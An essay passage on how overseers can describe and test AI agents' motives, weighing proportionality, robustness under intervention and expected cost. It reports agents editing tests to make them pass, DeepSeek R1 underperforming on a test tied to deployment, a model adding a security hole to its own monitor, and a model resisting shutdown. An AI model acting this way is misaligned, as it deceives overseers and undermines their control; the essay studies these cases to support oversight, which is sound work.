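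When a shop's coding agent edits a failing test, an overseer can choose how to describe its reason by asking in which other cases it would have edited a test. If it would have edited any failing test, "it edited the test because the delivery fee was wrong" is too specific. If it leaves passing tests alone, "it edited the test because it had been given a task" is too general. If both are true, "it edited the test because the test was failing" is about right.

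This rule is attractive because it can favour a high level of description without relying on anyone's preference for explanations that cite purposes. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* cites Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that won't go into a round hole. The shapes of the peg and hole explain this better than the exact arrangement of their particles, because many other arrangements with the same shapes would have had the same result. Similarly, "it makes the tests pass" could explain an agent's edit to some code better than a full record of its network's activations.

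But the preference for generality is hard to limit. Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or stimulated her brain with an electrode. The proportional cause would then seem to be "a red target, or food, or a tickle, or an electrode", but that isn't a better explanation. One remedy, from the philosopher James Woodward, is to keep causes separate if people can change them separately and they produce the effect in different ways.

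A related problem matters more to overseers, which is that a property can look like a cause when it only accompanies one. A coin's size and shape explain the sound it makes when it hits the floor, and its monetary value does not. Yet coins of different values usually differ in size or shape, so a coin with a different value would probably have made a different sound. Similarly, a proxy and the intended outcome usually occur together in training, and thinking about proportionality won't show which one the agent pursues. Someone has to test cases where the two differ, such as by moving the cheese out of the corner where it sat during training, just as testing the effect of a coin's value would require two coins of the same size and shape with different values.

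### What survives a change

*Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) uses a comparison from William James. Iron filings drawn to a magnet press against a card placed in their way, but Romeo, drawn to Juliet, climbs over a wall built between them. His goal stays the same while his route changes, so his wish to reach Juliet is a robust cause, one that would have had the same effect in many other circumstances. If he had instead tripped and fallen into her arms, a slightly different stumble would have landed him elsewhere.

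Lombrozo tested whether people treat purposes this way. In one of the stories that 64 participants read, Alice's juggling ball hits a stereo's "on" button while Bob is about to pull out the plug. Carol steps on the cord, which keeps the plug in, and the music starts. It wouldn't have started without both Alice and Carol, but only Alice's ball touched the stereo. When both women acted on purpose, participants rated them about equally as causes. When both acted by accident, participants rated Alice higher. A second set of stories, about machine parts and biological traits, gave a similar but weaker result.

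So people seem to care less about the physical route once they are thinking about purposes. Lombrozo suggests that good causal claims are "exportable", meaning they help us predict and control what happens in new situations. On this view, "the agent wants the tests to pass" implies that it would find another way if the first were blocked. The experiments show how people use such claims, not whether any particular claim about an agent is true, but they suggest that an overseer can check one by blocking the route and seeing whether the agent finds another.

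The rule is to keep whichever description still predicts the behaviour after the situation changes. This doesn't automatically favour descriptions of purpose. After the coin was moved, "it moves right" predicted the agent's behaviour better than "it wants the coin". *Why Did My Model Do That*, an investigation of misbehaving language models, reports that careful changes to the prompt or environment were by far the best way to check a hypothesis about a model's motives. It also raises the question of how to tell what such a change altered.

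Gerson and Aditya illustrate both points in *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* (2026). They gave DeepSeek R1 an arithmetic test and a file stating that models scoring above 50% would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Although this looks like self-preservation, R1's written reasoning often quoted a line in the prompt about finding out whether it could be deployed, and concluded that the user wanted a low score.

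Gerson and Aditya removed that line and made it clearer that the passage about consequences was not an instruction. Low scores fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another, close to the rate of honest mistakes. They conclude that R1 had been confused about what the user wanted. That is probably right, but they had also made the file longer, and they marked the passage as for developers only in one version and moved it to the bottom in the other. R1 may therefore have cared about deployment but paid less attention to the threat. A cleaner test would remove only the confusing line and leave the threat as prominent as before.

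No description of an agent's goals stays accurate under every change in the agent's circumstances, so it makes sense for an overseer to judge a description by the changes the agent is likely to meet. For a coding agent, those include read-only files and contradictory requests.

### What a mistake would cost

Gerson and Aditya also imagine a developer who catches a model adding a security hole to the code that monitors it. Clearer instructions may be enough if the model was confused, but the developer needs to do much more if it was trying to escape oversight. *Model Incrimination* studies six situations of this general kind and argues that worrying behaviour alone doesn't establish a bad motive. The developer still has to act while the motive is uncertain, and under ordinary decision theory, the best action is the one with the lowest expected loss.

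Suppose the shop's owner must decide whether the coding agent may change the payment code without review. Two descriptions fit its record so far: "it does what the user asked" and "it makes the tests pass". The owner thinks the second has a 10% chance of being right. Skipping review would cost $20,000 in refunds and repairs if the agent only makes the tests pass. Reviewing every change would waste $1,000 of a programmer's time if the agent does what the user asked. Other costs are the same either way.

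- Expected cost of trusting it: 0.10 × $20,000 = $2,000
- Expected cost of restricting it: 0.90 × $1,000 = $900

The owner should restrict the agent, even though the favourable description is nine times as likely as the unfavourable one. Trusting the agent has the lower expected loss only when the probability of the unfavourable description is below 1,000 / (1,000 + 20,000), or 4.8%.

Now suppose the owner can first run a trial in which a unit test contradicts the written request. An agent that makes tests pass edits the test 90% of the time, and one that does what the user asked edits it 5% of the time. If the agent leaves the test alone, the probability of the unfavourable description drops to 1.2%, and the owner can trust it. If it edits the test, the probability rises to 67%, and the restriction stays. Mistakes are still possible, but their expected cost falls:

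(0.10 × 0.10 × $20,000) + (0.90 × 0.05 × $1,000) = $245

The trial saves $900 − $245, so it is worth up to $655. The same calculation gives the value of each further trial:

| Trials so far | Probability that it only makes tests pass | Cheaper decision | Most that one more trial is worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | Restrict | $655 |
| Left the test alone once | 1.2% | Trust | $159 |
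| Left the test alone twice | 0.1% | Trust | $0 |
| Edited the test once | 67% | Restrict | $0 |

If a trial costs $300, the owner should run one and stop. After two good results, a third trial is worth nothing even though the owner isn't certain, because a bad result would raise the probability only to about 2%, still below 4.8%. After one bad result, a good one would lower it only to 17%, still too high.

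The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but an agent that recognises a trial may behave well every time, so a different kind of test would be worth more than a repeat. The 10% is also a guess. An owner who started at 3% would trust the agent without a trial, though the first trial would still be worth about $490.

A deeper objection is that this rule is for choosing an action, not a description, and the descriptions and their probabilities have to come from somewhere else. The choice also depends on whose costs the owner counts. Reviewing the agent's work costs the shop money, but if the agent gets the payment code wrong, customers may pay too much before anyone notices, so an owner who counts only the shop's losses will trust the agent too soon.

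### The three agents compared

The table applies each rule to the evidence now available:

| Rule | Agent that runs past the coin | Agent that fetches a useless key | Model that resists shutdown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best prediction for its length | It moves right | It goes to the goal, with some detours to keys | It finishes its task unless shutdown clearly comes first |
| Lowest that suffices | It moves right | It has a habit of going to keys | It has a habit of finishing tasks |
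| Proportional to the cause | It moves right, with or without a coin | Undecided between keys, any useful-looking object and an expected door | It resists because its work is unfinished |
| Survives interventions | It moves right | "It wants the key" fails, but a habit and an expected door remain possible | It tries to finish its task |
| Lowest expected cost | Don't rely on it to find anything that may move | Ignore the detours unless they do harm | Keep the off switch out of its reach |

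All five rules agree about the coin only because researchers moved it and then made the wall permeable. In the training levels alone, "it wants the coin" and "it moves right" are about equally short and predict equally well, and there are no interventions to distinguish them. Morgan's canon would still have favored "it moves right", which was correct. The canon would have done worse with the agent that Shah and colleagues trained on coins in the last 20% of each level. "It runs to the last stretch and gets the coin there" was enough to explain that agent's success in training, but the agent later collected coins elsewhere too.

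In the key example, the rules differ mostly on how much is still unknown. Under the canon, we would attribute the agent's behavior to a habit. Under proportionality, we would first need to find out whether a lamp or a hammer would have attracted the agent as much. Under the cost rule, we may not need the answer. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, the agent reached the goal in 71.4% of runs when one of two equally short routes contained a key, and in 75.5% of runs on matching grids without one. With about 100 runs of each kind, that difference could easily be due to chance. If a language agent collected passwords as casually, its overseer would have good reason to prevent it before learning why.

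In the shutdown case, the cost rule leads to a different conclusion from the other rules. The others all favour some version of "it finishes its task" over "it wants to survive", and Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* accordingly treats the behaviour more as a risk of accidents than as a sign that the model has its own agenda. Even so, an overseer who accepts this should protect the off switch, because an agent with either motive can disable it and protecting it has few drawbacks.

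The interventions also leave some doubt. When shutdown came after the maths, Gemini received a direct instruction to shut down, whereas in the original version it had learned that its next command would trigger a shutdown, so the two versions differed in more than whether the work was finished.

### Should an overseer move down when a description fails?

According to action identification theory, people who can't keep an action going while thinking of it in high-level terms tend to switch to lower-level ones, as when a cook stops thinking about dinner and looks for the kettle. An overseer could do the same when an agent does something unexpected, switching from "it fixes bugs" to "it changed line 12". This is only an analogy, because the theory describes how people control their own actions. None of its experiments tested whether the habit helps people supervise machines.

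Lower-level descriptions are usually easier to check, and an overseer who reads the actual edit may notice that the expected fee changed from 5 to 7. But a high-level description can fail for reasons other than its level. "It wants to reach the cheese" was wrong about the mouse that ignored the cheese and headed for the corner, yet the better description, "it wants to reach the corner", is at much the same level. In the case of Claude's workarounds on real websites, engineers who looked only at each technical fault would have needed a higher-level description to see what connected them.

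According to the theory, people who have moved to a low level of description are also more open to new meanings that others offer, as the coffee drinkers with the heavy cups seemed to be. If overseers are similar, one who has just read 300 lines of edits may be especially ready to accept the agent's own summary of what the edits achieved. It seems sensible to gather evidence at the low level, then write at least two higher-level descriptions that fit it before reading the summary.

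### Several levels, one decision

There may be no single right level. Lombrozo and Wilkenfeld, in *Mechanistic Versus Functional Understanding*, point out that people can explain and predict many things both by their parts and by their functions. A developer and a user may need different descriptions of the same edit, and both can be true. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that in neural networks a procedure is hard to separate from the machinery that runs it, so a good explanation of a model may have to combine levels.

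Pluralism of this kind is hard to deny, but an overseer still has to make a single decision about whether to approve. One answer is that the overseer can choose an action without settling on one description. The shop's owner never decided whether the agent did what the user asked or only made tests pass, but included both descriptions in the calculation with their probabilities. When two descriptions lead to the same action, as they do with the off switch, nobody needs to choose between them.

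Weighing several descriptions of an agent at once is harder for people than it is in a formula. In an earlier study that Lombrozo describes, participants learned about an animal that eats blueberries, which turn its feathers blue, and the blue feathers attract mates. Participants who explained the blue feathers by their purpose later gave less weight to the blueberries when deciding whether something belonged to the species. Explaining an agent's behavior by its purpose may similarly lead an overseer to neglect the mechanism, even if the overseer would agree that both matter. Incident reports and approval forms often make this worse by leaving room for only one cause. A form with fields for the likeliest description, the one that still fits and would be most harmful to overlook, and an observation that would distinguish them would at least keep the second description under consideration until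 someone had tested it.
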